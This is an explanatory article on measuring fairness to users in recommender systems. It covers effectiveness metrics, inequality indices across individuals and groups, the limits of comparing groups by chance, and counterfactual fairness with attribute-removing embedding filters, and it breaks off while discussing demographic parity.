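# Fairness to users of recommender systems when sensitive attributes are missing: individual, group and counterfactual measures

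## What does it mean for a recommender system to be fair to its users?

A recommender system is software that takes a large catalogue of items, such as films, news stories or job advertisements, and picks a few that a particular person will probably want. Some people find most of their recommendations useful, while others find almost none useful. This difference may be related to a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or ethnicity, on which unequal treatment is widely considered wrong or is illegal. Research on user fairness tries to measure such differences and determine which are unfair.

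The field has no agreed standard of fairness. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 160 publications and concluded that a general definition of a fair recommendation may be impossible. They also found that most of the papers do not state the moral claim behind the measure they use. It therefore helps to begin with how recommender systems work, because every fairness measure discussed here takes its input from these systems.

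### From interaction records to a list of ten

A recommender system usually works from an interaction record, a log of what each user rated, clicked, played or bought. *Recommender Systems*, an introduction to the subject by Castells and Jannach (2023), gives a toy example with five users and five items. Below, each column is a user (u1 to u5) and each row is an item (i1 to i5). The numbers are ratings, and an empty cell means the user never rated the item.

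| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 3 | | | 4 | 3 |
| i2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | | |
| i3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| i4 | ? | | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| i5 | ? | 5 | | 3 | |

The two question marks are u1's missing ratings for i4 and i5, which the recommender has to predict. Nearest-neighbour methods are among the oldest techniques for this and are still competitive. Such a method computes how closely each other user's ratings resemble those of u1, keeps the most similar users, and averages their ratings of the missing item, giving closer matches more weight. User u2 gave i2 and i3 the same ratings as u1 did, and gave i5 a 5. The only other rating of i5 is a 3, while i4 received a 1 and two 2s. If the method keeps all four neighbours and gives each a positive weight, it predicts a rating between 3 and 5 for i5 and between 1 and 2 for i4, so i5 goes to the top of u1's list.

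Researchers call this family of methods collaborative filtering. Newer versions represent each user and each item as a short list of learned numbers and combine the two lists to predict the user's interest in the item. Most systems now work from clicks and purchases instead of star ratings, so a cell holds either a 1 or nothing. These data are noisier, because a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item, and an empty cell may mean that the user disliked the item or never came across it. Whatever the method, the system gives every candidate item a relevance score, sorts the items by score and shows the top few, often ten in research.

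None of this required knowing u1's gender or age, but the result is not necessarily neutral. Behaviour partly reflects personal characteristics, and Vassøy and Langseth (2023) note in their survey of methods, *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, that researchers widely reject the idea that leaving the attribute out of the model is enough to prevent discrimination. Service can also be unequal simply because collaborative filtering works poorly with little data, so a newcomer with a handful of clicks will tend to get a worse list than a heavy user, whoever they are.

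### Testing a recommender offline

The most direct way to test a recommender is to run it on a live platform and watch what people do. Few academic researchers have a platform, so they test offline on an existing log. They hide part of the log, train the recommender on the rest, have it produce a list for each user, and check the lists against the hidden part. Castells and Jannach favour training on everything before a single date and testing on everything after it. Splitting the log at random is more flexible, but it can leak information about the future into the training data, such as that a film was about to become popular.

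The check gives each user an effectiveness score from 0 to 1, which measures how well the list matches what the user turned out to like. The simplest such score is precision at ten (P@10), the share of the ten recommended items that are relevant to the user. If the hidden part of a user's record contains eight films she liked, and three of them appear among her ten recommendations, her P@10 is 3/10 = 0.3. The positions of the three films in the list do not affect the score.

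NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does depend on the order of the list. Each relevant item earns credit, and the credit shrinks with every step down the list. The total is divided by what the best possible ordering would have earned, so a perfect list scores 1. This division also makes NDCG less vulnerable to a problem with P@10. A user with only four relevant films in the hidden part can never score above 0.4 on P@10, however good the recommender. Some of the inequality in P@10 scores therefore comes from the length of people's records and not from how well the system treats them.

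Recommenders tend to score low in offline tests. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested seven recommenders on four datasets. Their user-based nearest-neighbour model averaged a P@10 of about 0.15 on a music dataset and about 0.01, or roughly one relevant item in every eighty recommended, on a dataset of shared videos. Scores are low partly because researchers usually count an item with no recorded interaction as irrelevant, although the user might have liked it (Rampisela, 2025, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*). The recommenders that do best offline also often fail to do best online, and Castells and Jannach describe the correlation between the two kinds of test as weak or missing. Offline fairness results are calculated from these scores, so they cannot be more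 trustworthy than the scores are.

Researchers often use rank correlation to check whether two measures would put the same recommenders in the same order. It ranges from -1 to 1, where 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and -1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. The two usual versions are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Kendall's tau is based on the number of pairs of recommenders that both orderings place the same way round, minus the number they place opposite ways round. Spearman's rho compares each recommender's position in the two orderings.

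### Why poor service can matter

Fairness to users concerns what people receive from the system, while fairness to item providers concerns whether sellers, artists or employers get a reasonable share of exposure.

Job recommendation is the standard example of why fairness to users matters. Deldjoo and colleagues single it out as an area where there is a public debate about discrimination outside computer science. It is easier to doubt that fairness matters much in film recommendation, where a bad list means a few extra minutes of scrolling.

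*Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) reports a randomised trial of job recommendations with over 1,250 participants. Some recommendations were based on a person's previous jobs and others on a skill profile taken at enrolment, and both kinds tended to improve job-finding rates. The profile-based kind was particularly effective for people with limited experience whose previous job had been a poor match. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) also carried out two experiments on job recommenders in partnership with France Travail, the French public employment service. If good recommendations help people into work, a system that keeps sending some users irrelevant vacancies makes their search harder than everyone else's, which is Rampisela's example of unfairness to users.

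A job recommender can also go wrong in a way that has little to do with relevance, for example by disproportionately steering certain groups towards low-paid jobs (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Recommendation*). Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited China's four largest job boards with male and female worker profiles that were otherwise identical. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 percent less, asked for 0.9 percent less experience and came from smaller firms. Their advertisements also contained slightly more stereotypically female wording, such as requests for patience or beauty. Zhang and Kuhn describe these gaps as precisely estimated but modest, and trace them mainly to the matching of job advertisements with the gender that new workers declare in their résumés.

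Those numbers are too small to support the stronger versions of the worry, at least for these boards. But the audit detected something that an effectiveness score can miss. A system can achieve equal effectiveness without equal content, or the reverse. For example, a woman may have applied only to low-paid jobs, perhaps because the board had always shown her those. If the system recommends ten more such jobs and she applies to eight, her P@10 is 0.8. By this measure the board has served her very well, because the measure is based on her own past behaviour.

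### Three approaches and the data they need

Researchers have approached user fairness in three main ways.

Group fairness means similar average treatment or effectiveness across groups defined by an attribute. Researchers usually compute an effectiveness score for every user, average the scores within each group, such as women and men, and compare the averages. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stairway to Fairness* for groups based on gender, age and country, among others. The calculation requires the recommendation lists, the held-out interactions and a recorded attribute value for each user it covers. Using it to measure fairness also assumes that the groups should fare equally. That assumption is uncontroversial for ethnicity but less so for other attributes. For example, Rampisela cites an argument that paying subscribers should get better recommendations than free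 users.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a user would get the same recommendations if their sensitive attribute were different. The formal definition relies on a model of cause and effect. Applying it requires the attribute and a way to find out what the user would have been recommended with a different one. An auditor who creates the profiles, as Zhang and Kuhn did, can set the gender field. The alternative recommendations are much harder to work out for real users with years of past behaviour, because their gender may have influenced what they clicked on.

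Individual fairness means treating similar individuals similarly, an idea that Dwork and colleagues formalized in 2012. Recommender researchers often simplify this to making recommendations similarly effective for all users, partly because they do not agree on what makes two users similar. Measuring the simplified form requires no user attributes, only user identifiers, interaction records and recommendation lists. A measure that uses only these is an attribute-free measure.

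This difference in data requirements matters because platforms and researchers often do not know their users' attributes. Rampisela and colleagues (2026) attribute this to privacy and incomplete data, and point out that most work on group and counterfactual fairness depends on these attributes.

### Six users and one number

A small example shows what an attribute-free measure has to work with. Take six invented users with these P@10 scores, which are far higher than real ones but easy to add up:

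| User | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P@10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A gets nine good suggestions out of ten and C gets one, but a developer who looked only at the average of 0.5 would be pleased and would miss this difference.

The Gini index expresses that spread as a single number. Economists know it as a measure of income inequality; recommender researchers put effectiveness scores in the place of incomes. For n users with scores x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

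Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of users) / (2n × sum of all scores)

The numerator adds up the differences between users' scores. A's score differs from the other five by 0.4, 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, a total of 2.4. The differences between B and the four users after it add 1.0. C against D, E and F adds 1.2, D against E and F adds 0.9, and E against F adds 0.3, which brings the total to 5.8. The numerator counts each pair twice, once in each order, so it is 11.6. The scores sum to 3.0, so the denominator is 2 × 6 × 3.0 = 36. The Gini index is 11.6/36 ≈ 0.32.

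(Some papers write the denominator differently. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, who apply the index to how often a system recommends each item, use 2n² times the mean. Since n times the mean is the sum, the two versions agree.)

A value of 0 would mean that all six users had the same score. The maximum for six users is 5/6, or 0.83, which occurs when one user has a positive score and the rest score zero. With thousands of users, the maximum is very close to 1. Because the formula divides by the sum of the scores, it measures relative inequality. If the recommender became half as good for everybody, the differences and the sum would both halve, and the index would stay at 0.32. If every user scored zero, the sum would be zero and the index would be undefined.

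The index also stays at 0.32 if A and C trade scores, or if all six scores are reassigned at random, because the formula doesn't depend on which person holds which score. A researcher can therefore compute it without any sensitive attribute, but the same value can describe very different situations. The poorly served users, C and F, might be the only two people over 60, or the only two women, or they might have nothing in common except that they joined last week and have barely clicked on anything. Many people would call the first two cases discrimination and the third a shortage of data, but the index is 0.32 in all three. A platform or an outside researcher with only the log has to work out what they can say about fairness without knowing who the users are.

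## How is fairness between groups of users measured, and what does it miss?

When a platform knows its users' genders, a researcher can check whether women and men get equally good recommendations. The method is the ordinary offline test with one extra step. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a monograph on search engines and recommenders, gives the average for a group G as:

μ_G = (sum of the effectiveness scores of the users in G) / (number of users in G)

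The recommender, the held-out data and the individual scores all stay the same.

Suppose that A, B and C from the earlier example are women and D, E and F are men. The women's average P@10 is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5 and the men's is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. The gap is 0, so the system is fair by this measure, although the Gini index across the six individuals is still 0.32. If A, B and D are the women instead, and everyone's recommendations stay the same, the women's average is 0.73 and the men's is 0.27. The gap is now 0.47 because the differences between individuals are related to gender.

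Several measures can summarise the differences among more than two groups. The table shows six of them for four invented age groups of equal size, whose averages are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest group average minus the lowest | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap over all pairs of groups | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of a group average from the mean of the averages | 0.07 |
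| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by that mean | 0.24 |
| Gini index | The formula for individuals, applied to group averages | 0.13 |
| Worst-off groups | Mean of the lowest quarter of group averages | 0.20 |

A developer can improve the first five values by making recommendations worse for the best-served group, but doing so does not improve the worst-off measure. This is an advantage of the worst-off measure, because good recommendations for one user are not usually the reason another user gets bad ones. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* argues that lowering quality for well-served users for the sake of fairness is arguably unfair.

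All six measures weight groups equally, so a group of two people affects the result as much as a group of two hundred. The F-statistic, borrowed from significance testing, takes group size into account. It divides the variation between group averages by the variation among members within each group, adjusting for the number of groups and users. If group membership is unrelated to the scores, the F-statistic is about 1.

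Some measures use a different definition of fairness. Rampisela describes a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions, that scores a system as fair when group averages are proportional to group sizes. Two groups of different sizes are therefore scored as unfairly treated when their averages are equal. If one group is nine times the size of the other, equal averages give a score of 0.74, where 0 is perfectly fair.

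### Differences by age and gender

Researchers were comparing groups of users in this way by 2015, when Schedl, Hauger and colleagues tested music recommenders on about 200 million listening events from Last.fm. They grouped listeners by age, gender, country and favourite genre, and found that performance varied greatly between groups.

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, an early study that others later reproduced, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained collaborative filtering algorithms on film ratings and music plays. The ratings came from MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings, and the plays from two Last.fm datasets. They computed NDCG for each user's list and compared the averages by age group and by gender, recorded as female or male. Gender groups differed by more than chance would explain, and so did age groups in some cases. However, the differences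 were not always in the same direction, and the larger group did not always get better recommendations.

Ekstrand and colleagues also tested whether the length of users' records explained the differences, but the differences remained after they adjusted for it with a linear model. When they resampled the training data so that women and men were equally represented, the gaps shrank substantially. Women make up only about 28 percent of MovieLens 1M users (Ungruh and colleagues, 2025), so an algorithm trained on the full data plausibly learns mostly men's tastes. The resampling was useful for diagnosing the problem, but discarding men's ratings would be a poor remedy on a real platform.

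*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) reproduced and extended this work. Recommendation quality fell steadily with age and was lower for women than for men.

### Inequality between groups and within them

A gap of 0 between the first pair of groups is hard to compare with a Gini index of 0.32 across the same six people, because the two numbers come from different formulas. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem for algorithmic decisions in general with inequality indices that split exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

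They used a family of indices called generalised entropy. With its parameter set to 2, the index is the variance of the scores divided by twice the square of their mean. The six users' scores have a variance of 0.083 and a mean of 0.5, so the index is 0.167. The grouping affects only how this total divides into between-group and within-group parts, which are 0 and 0.167 when A, B and C are the women, and 0.109 and 0.058 when A, B and D are.

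An algorithm can have less inequality between groups than another but more inequality in total. Speicher and colleagues give an example with two algorithms that each make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, about the same ten people in three groups. A person's benefit is 2 for an undeserved loan, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrongful refusal. Total inequality is 0.2 under the first algorithm and 0.3 under the second. The between-group part is 0.025 under the first and 0 under the second, which gives all three groups an average benefit of exactly 1. A developer who looked only at the between-group part would choose the second algorithm, although its total inequality is 50% higher. In experiments, Speicher and colleagues found that methods for removing group differences can raise within-group inequality enough to increase the total.

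The Atkinson index, another measure of income inequality, does the same job with different arithmetic. Its parameter sets how strongly it penalises inequality. At 0.5, the calculation averages the square roots of the scores, squares the result and compares it with the plain average. For the six users this gives 0.449 against 0.5, so the index is 1 − 0.449/0.5 = 0.10. Roughly speaking, the unequal scores are worth as much as a score of 0.449 for everybody. The two parts combine by multiplication:

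1 − total = (1 − between-group part) × (1 − within-group part)

If A, B and C are the women, the within-group part is 0.10 and the between-group part is 0.0004. Both groups average 0.5, but the between-group part is slightly above zero because the women's scores are a little more spread out than the men's and the index discounts them more heavily.

### Group and individual scores on the same data

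In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues applied the same families of measures to groups and to individuals. They used three datasets, which were MovieLens 1M, which records film viewers' gender, age and occupation; JobRec, a set of job applications that records job seekers' degree, years of experience and field of study; and LFM-1B, a log of over a billion Last.fm plays that records listeners' gender, age and country. They merged ages, jobs and countries into a few broad categories, then combined all three attributes in each dataset to form intersectional groups, such as working women aged 25 to 49.

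The recommenders were four small open language models from 2024: GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt listed up to ten items from the user's past, included up to ten later items as examples of good recommendations, and asked for ten more. The researchers ran each model with and without the user's three attributes in the prompt, making eight runs per dataset. A text-matching program compared the recommended titles with the held-out items. The researchers applied ten group measures and three individual ones (the standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index).

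The table shows the NDCG results for GLM-4-9B with the history-only prompt.

| | MovieLens 1M | JobRec | LFM-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test users | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Intersectional groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Smallest and largest group | 2 and 279 | 1 and 70 | 1 and 4,260 |
| Average NDCG | 0.231 | 0.041 | 0.462 |
| Share of users with at least one hit | 0.377 | 0.054 | 0.658 |
| Gini across groups | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.162 |
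| Gini across individuals | 0.705 | 0.956 | 0.462 |
| Standard deviation across groups | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| Standard deviation across individuals | 0.330 | 0.183 | 0.380 |

On MovieLens 1M and LFM-1B, recommendations look fairly equal across groups but not across individuals. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that recommendations can be fair to groups but very unfair to individuals, and that group scores may hide unfairness within groups. They report similar results for two collaborative filtering recommenders. They also found that no individual measure reliably ranked the eight runs in the same order as a group measure, so they recommend reporting both types of measure.

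Much of the individual inequality comes from users whose ten recommendations contained no hit, who made up 62 percent of users on MovieLens 1M. If those users score 0 and all the others have the same positive score, the Gini index is already 0.62, so variation among users with at least one hit adds only the remaining 0.08 or so.

On JobRec, by contrast, the recommender barely worked. Its hit rate of 0.054 means that only about 28 of the 523 job seekers received even one relevant job title, so many of the 36 groups were bound to have no successes. The group Gini of 0.828 therefore reflects very poor recommendations for nearly everyone and is not strong evidence of discrimination by degree or field of study.

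Rampisela and colleagues also varied the number of attributes used to define groups. They averaged the fairness scores over all groupings by one attribute, then by two, and finally used all three at once. Differences between groups generally grew with each added attribute, while inequality within groups hardly changed. Inequality within groups was always higher than inequality between groups, and almost as high as inequality across all individuals. For the MovieLens run in the table, the Atkinson index is 0.636 across individuals and 0.015 between groups, which leaves a within-group part of 0.63.

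The one exception was JobRec, where the within-group standard deviation rose as the number of groups increased and sometimes exceeded the individual standard deviation. This can happen because each group is weighted by its share of the total effectiveness. A group in which everyone scored 0 therefore drops out of the sum, and its lack of spread doesn't lower the result.

Adding the attributes to the prompt made little difference in most runs. With GLM-4-9B on MovieLens 1M, the group Gini rose from 0.130 to 0.161, while with Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.255 to 0.195. The clear exception was Ministral-8B on LFM-1B, where average NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208 and the group Gini rose from 0.285 to 0.358. Rampisela and colleagues tentatively attributed this to a relatively strong gender bias in that model. Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness in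 Large Language Model Recommender System*, also found mostly stable results for gender in a language-model recommender. Results were less stable for age, and the deviations grew when they put more examples in the prompt. They ran the experiment mainly to illustrate their framework, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

### What random groups would show

The contrast between 0.130 and 0.705 is large partly because averaging shrinks differences, whatever the groups are. Across the ten ways to split the six users into two groups of three, the gap between the groups averages 0.20, while two individual users differ by 0.39 on average. Randomly assigned groups would therefore also be more equal than the individuals, on average.

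The same check can be applied to MovieLens 1M. If a group of n users is a random sample, its average typically differs from the overall average by the standard deviation across individual users divided by the square root of n. That standard deviation is 0.33 and the median group has 31 members, so chance alone would produce differences of 0.33/√31 ≈ 0.06. The observed standard deviation across groups is 0.055.

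This calculation is rough because the groups range from 2 to 279 members, and small groups vary by chance much more than large ones. Using the twelve group sizes listed in Rampisela's thesis raises the chance figure to about 0.09, or about 0.07 without the two-person group (non-working women aged 50 or over). Either way, the groups differ no more than random groups would.

The F-statistic, which accounts for group size, is also consistent with chance differences between groups. It is 0.47 for this run and ranges from 0.47 to 1.65 across all eight MovieLens runs. A conventional significance test with this many groups and users would require about 1.8.

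Chance can also make the differences between groups grow as users are divided into more groups. Splitting the 620 film viewers by gender gives groups of 457 and 163, large enough that random assignment would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.015 between them. Dividing the same people into twelve groups raises that to about 0.09. The growth in the observed differences is therefore not enough to show that people with a particular combination of attributes get worse recommendations.

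The results differ for LFM-1B, which has many more users. Its eight F-statistics range from 1.8 to 4.4, and an F-statistic would exceed 1.7 by chance only about one time in a hundred. Such thresholds are approximate, because the test assumes normally distributed scores and many of the NDCG scores are zero. The listeners' attributes seem to be related to how well the recommenders serve them, but only slightly. The F-statistics imply that gender, age band and continent together account for 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the variation in individual scores.

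The ordinary standard deviation misses this. For the run in the table it is 0.149 across the LFM-1B groups, and chance would give about 0.15, judging by the group sizes in Rampisela's thesis, which differ slightly from the paper's. Most of that spread comes from a few groups with one or two listeners, and it hides the smaller but better-established differences between groups of thousands.

Tiny groups can distort other measures even more. On MovieLens 1M, generalised cross entropy, one of the ten group measures, was 0.028 for GLM-4-9B and about 660 for Ministral-8B. The formula produces a jump that large when just one group's average is exactly zero, which can easily happen in a group of two users.

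This weakens the claim that group scores "mask" unfairness. The claim is arithmetically true, since an average always hides the spread around it, and the six users show how completely it can do so. But "mask" implies that the chosen attributes conceal something, when random groups would conceal it too. Some of the spread that averaging removes is also noise. A user's NDCG may depend on a few held-out films, so two users whom the system serves equally well can get quite different scores by chance. The study does not separate chance from lasting differences in service, and the individual Gini of 0.705 includes both.

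A chance-level result also doesn't prove that the groups are equally well served. With 457 men and 163 women, the gender gap in NDCG would have to be about 0.06, a quarter of the average score, to be distinguishable from noise. A much smaller gap could still be a serious problem for a platform. Splitting the data by date and filtering out users with short records left only 620 of the roughly 6,000 people in MovieLens 1M. A study with more test users could detect much smaller gaps.

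A more reliable procedure would be to shuffle the group labels among the users a thousand times, recompute the fairness measure each time, and report where the value for the real labels falls among the shuffled values. This works for any of the ten measures and takes very little computation, because the recommendations stay the same.

### The case for comparing groups

Even where attributes explain less than one percent of the variation, there are good reasons to compare groups, including legal ones. Discrimination law protects people from worse treatment on grounds such as sex or ethnicity, but offers little protection against inequality between people who don't differ in these ways. Speicher and colleagues argue for counting inequality within groups too, but accept that legal reasons may justify focusing on differences between groups.

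It is less clear how far the law applies to recommendation. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* compares a gap in recommendation quality with disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others. The comparison is imperfect because a lender makes a decision about an applicant, whereas a recommender that serves one user well takes nothing away from another and may not break any legal or ethical norm by doing so. The monograph therefore uses a separate term, disparate effectiveness. The legal argument seems stronger when the recommended items differ in how much they benefit users, as when a job board shows women lower-paid jobs.

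Social disadvantage is another reason to compare groups. A user who gets a poor list by bad luck may get a better one next week, but a user whose tastes are rare in the training data because few similar people use the service will probably keep getting poor lists, and may have the same experience on other services with similar users. A Gini index computed over individuals treats these two users alike. Averaging over a group hides differences between its members, but it also removes much of the luck, which makes a small systematic disadvantage visible.

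Measuring a gap between groups can also help researchers find its cause, as in the resampling experiment by Ekstrand and colleagues. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes another example, a 2017 study by Mehrotra and colleagues of a search system that worked better for older users than for younger ones. When the researchers compared only searches of similar type and difficulty, the differences by age and gender fell almost to zero. Younger users were getting worse results because they typed queries that were harder to answer.

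The monograph argues convincingly that this does not prove the system was fair, since the younger users were still less well served and the engineers now knew which queries to work on. It also warns that matching discards every search with no counterpart in the other group, and the worst service may be concentrated in those searches. Some gaps may not be real, because two equally satisfied groups can click differently. An engineer can investigate any of these problems only after discovering that the poorly served users have something in common.

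## What does counterfactual fairness ask of a recommender, and can it be tested?

Comparing averages can show that women get worse recommendations than men, but not whether one particular woman would have received a different list if she had been a man. Counterfactual fairness is about that second comparison. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness*, for predictions such as how well an applicant will do at law school. A predictor meets their definition if, for every person:

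P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The sensitive attribute, such as gender |
| a and a′ | The person's real value of A, and any other possible value |
| X = x | Everything else on record about the person |
| U | Background factors that nobody recorded and that nothing on record causes |
| Ŷ and y | The system's output, and one possible value of it |
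| A←a′ | "With A set to a′" |

Both sides describe the same person, so her real attribute and real record appear after the vertical bar on each side. The left side is the probability of output y for her as she is, and the right side is the probability of y if her attribute had been a′. The two probabilities must be equal for every possible output and every value of the attribute.

### What changes in the imagined world

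Setting the attribute to a different value also changes whatever the attribute causes, and only things that don't depend on it stay fixed. The definition therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations representing what causes what.

Suppose that on an invented job board, X is the number of part-time jobs among a user's last 20 clicks, and that X = U + 3A, where U is the user's background factor and A is 1 for women and 0 for men. Anna has clicked on seven part-time jobs. Working out the list she would get as a man takes three steps. The first is to infer her background factor from her record, which gives U = 7 − 3 = 4. The second is to set A to 0. The third is to recompute everything that depends on A. This gives X = 4, so as a man she would have clicked on four part-time jobs.

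A recommender that ignores gender can still be counterfactually unfair. Suppose it puts part-time jobs at the top for anyone with at least five clicks on them. Anna has 7 clicks in the real world but 4 in the imagined one, so she gets these jobs at the top only in the real world. A second recommender subtracts 3 from women's counts before applying the same threshold. Anna's adjusted count is 4 in both worlds, so she gets the same list in both. This recommender is counterfactually fair, but it needs her gender to make the adjustment.

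The result depends on the equation. A difference of three clicks between the average woman and the average man would support the figure of 3, provided nothing else influences both gender and clicking. But the equation also assumes that the shift is three clicks for everybody, and no data can confirm that, because nobody can observe Anna as both a woman and a man. Silva (2024), one of the four who proposed the definition, shows in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still imply that different predictors are counterfactually fair. Anna might have clicked on four part-time jobs as a man, or on nine, and both numbers can fit the click counts of all the women and men on the board.

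Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and call such models provisional conjectures. Using survey data on 21,790 US law students, they fitted a causal model in which race, sex and an unrecorded trait called knowledge influence grades and test scores. They then assumed the model was right, which all their conclusions depend on, and used it to generate records for the same students with a different race or sex. Ordinary predictions of first-year grades shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex did. Predictions based only on the inferred knowledge satisfy the definition of counterfactual fairness by construction, but they raise the typical error from 0.873 to 0.929.

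### The version for recommenders

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the definition in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*. A recommender is counterfactually fair if, for every user:

P(L_z | X = x, Z = z) = P(L_z′ | X = x, Z = z)

L is the user's list of top recommendations. Z is the set of sensitive attributes, with real values z and imagined values z′. L_z′ is the list the user would have received with z′. The equation must hold for every possible list, so the items themselves have to stay the same, and replacing them with different items of equal quality isn't enough.

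X is narrower here than in the original definition, covering only the user's features that don't depend on the sensitive attributes. It excludes the user's interaction history, because Li and colleagues' causal diagram has arrows to that history from both X and the sensitive attributes. A woman's viewing history would therefore be different in the imagined world, although the definition doesn't specify how.

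It is not obvious which features belong in X, because the choice depends on assumptions about the world. Li and colleagues give the example of a college applicant whose gender changes while her grades and recommendation letters stay the same. Kusner and colleagues instead allowed race and sex to influence grades. The same admissions system could therefore be counterfactually fair under one set of assumptions but not the other.

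### Removing an attribute from what the system has learned

Li and colleagues (2021) focused on the embedding, the list of learned numbers that represents each user, rather than trying to work out anyone's alternative history. They reasoned that if the embedding carried no information about gender, the recommendations computed from it could not depend on gender either. An embedding can contain traces of gender even if the system has no gender field. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transferable Fairness for Cold-Start Recommendation* that if discrimination has pushed women into lower-paid jobs, a job recommender can learn that pattern from their histories.

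They therefore passed each embedding through a filter, a small neural network that outputs a new embedding of the same length. A second network, the classifier, tries to guess the user's gender from the filtered version. The two train against each other. The recommender and filter adjust to reduce

recommendation error − λ × classifier error

so they gain from good recommendations and from wrong guesses about gender. Then the classifier gets ten rounds of training to improve its guesses, and the cycle repeats. A larger λ gives more weight to hiding the attribute.

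The method is "personalized" because users can choose which attributes the system should disregard. One version trains a separate filter for every combination of attributes, which means seven filters for three attributes but 1,023 for ten. The other trains one filter per attribute and averages the outputs of those the user selected. During training, the program selected each attribute at random with a probability of one half, and no real users made choices in the experiments.

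To check the result, Li and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict the attributes from the filtered embeddings of 80 percent of users, then tested them on the remaining 20 percent. They reported the AUC (area under the curve), which for gender is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They used two datasets, MovieLens 1M and a record of 5,382 insurance purchases by 1,231 customers. The table gives the AUC for biased matrix factorisation, a standard method and one of the four recommenders they tested.

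| Attribute | Before filtering | Separate filters | Combined filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: gender | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MovieLens: age | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MovieLens: occupation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Insurance: gender | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Insurance: marital status | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Insurance: occupation | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Filtering removed most of the leakage. Across all four recommenders, the highest AUC after filtering was 0.61. The insurance dataset is too small to show whether the remaining leakage is real, because with about 250 test users an AUC varies by roughly 0.04 by chance. On MovieLens, the AUC for gender varies by chance by only about 0.02, so some information about gender probably survived the combined filters.

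Filtering out sensitive attributes reduced accuracy moderately. On MovieLens, the same recommender's NDCG over the top five films fell from 0.496 to 0.478 when separate filters removed gender, and to 0.457 when they removed all three attributes, a loss of 8 percent. These scores are high because the recommender only had to rank a film the user had watched against 100 random ones. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over all users, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell equally for women and men, or for people with common and rare tastes.

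An AUC near 0.5 is also limited evidence that the filter removed the sensitive information, because the fresh classifiers had the same design as the one it was trained to defeat. A more powerful classifier might recover more.

The method needs attribute labels for both training and testing. The classifier used in training learns from each user's true gender, although some later methods need labels for only some of the users. The fresh classifiers used in testing also need true values to learn from. Once the system is in use, it needs no labels, because the filter takes only the embedding and the user's choice of attributes. A new user can therefore ask the system to disregard her gender without revealing it, although this depends on labels already collected from many other users.

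Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024) replaced the many filters with a single model in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*. Their model splits a user's embedding into one part for each attribute and one part for tastes unrelated to any of them. When a user selects attributes to exclude, the model leaves out those parts and merges the rest. To preserve accuracy, it keeps all the information about the unselected attributes, even where this overlaps with the selected ones. However, if occupation helps to predict gender, keeping all the information about occupation should also keep some about gender. This model too needs labels for training.

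### Independence is not the same as an unchanged list

The AUC test measures whether embeddings and attributes are statistically related among real users, while counterfactual fairness concerns what would happen to each user if their sensitive attribute were different, which nobody can observe. Researchers disagree about whether a statistical test can stand in for the counterfactual one, and their dispute centers on demographic parity, the requirement that a system's outputs have the same distribution in every group. For a recommender, this would mean that if half of the men get a list of crime films, half of the women do too. Unlike the group measures discussed earlier, demographic parity does not consider how much people like their lists.

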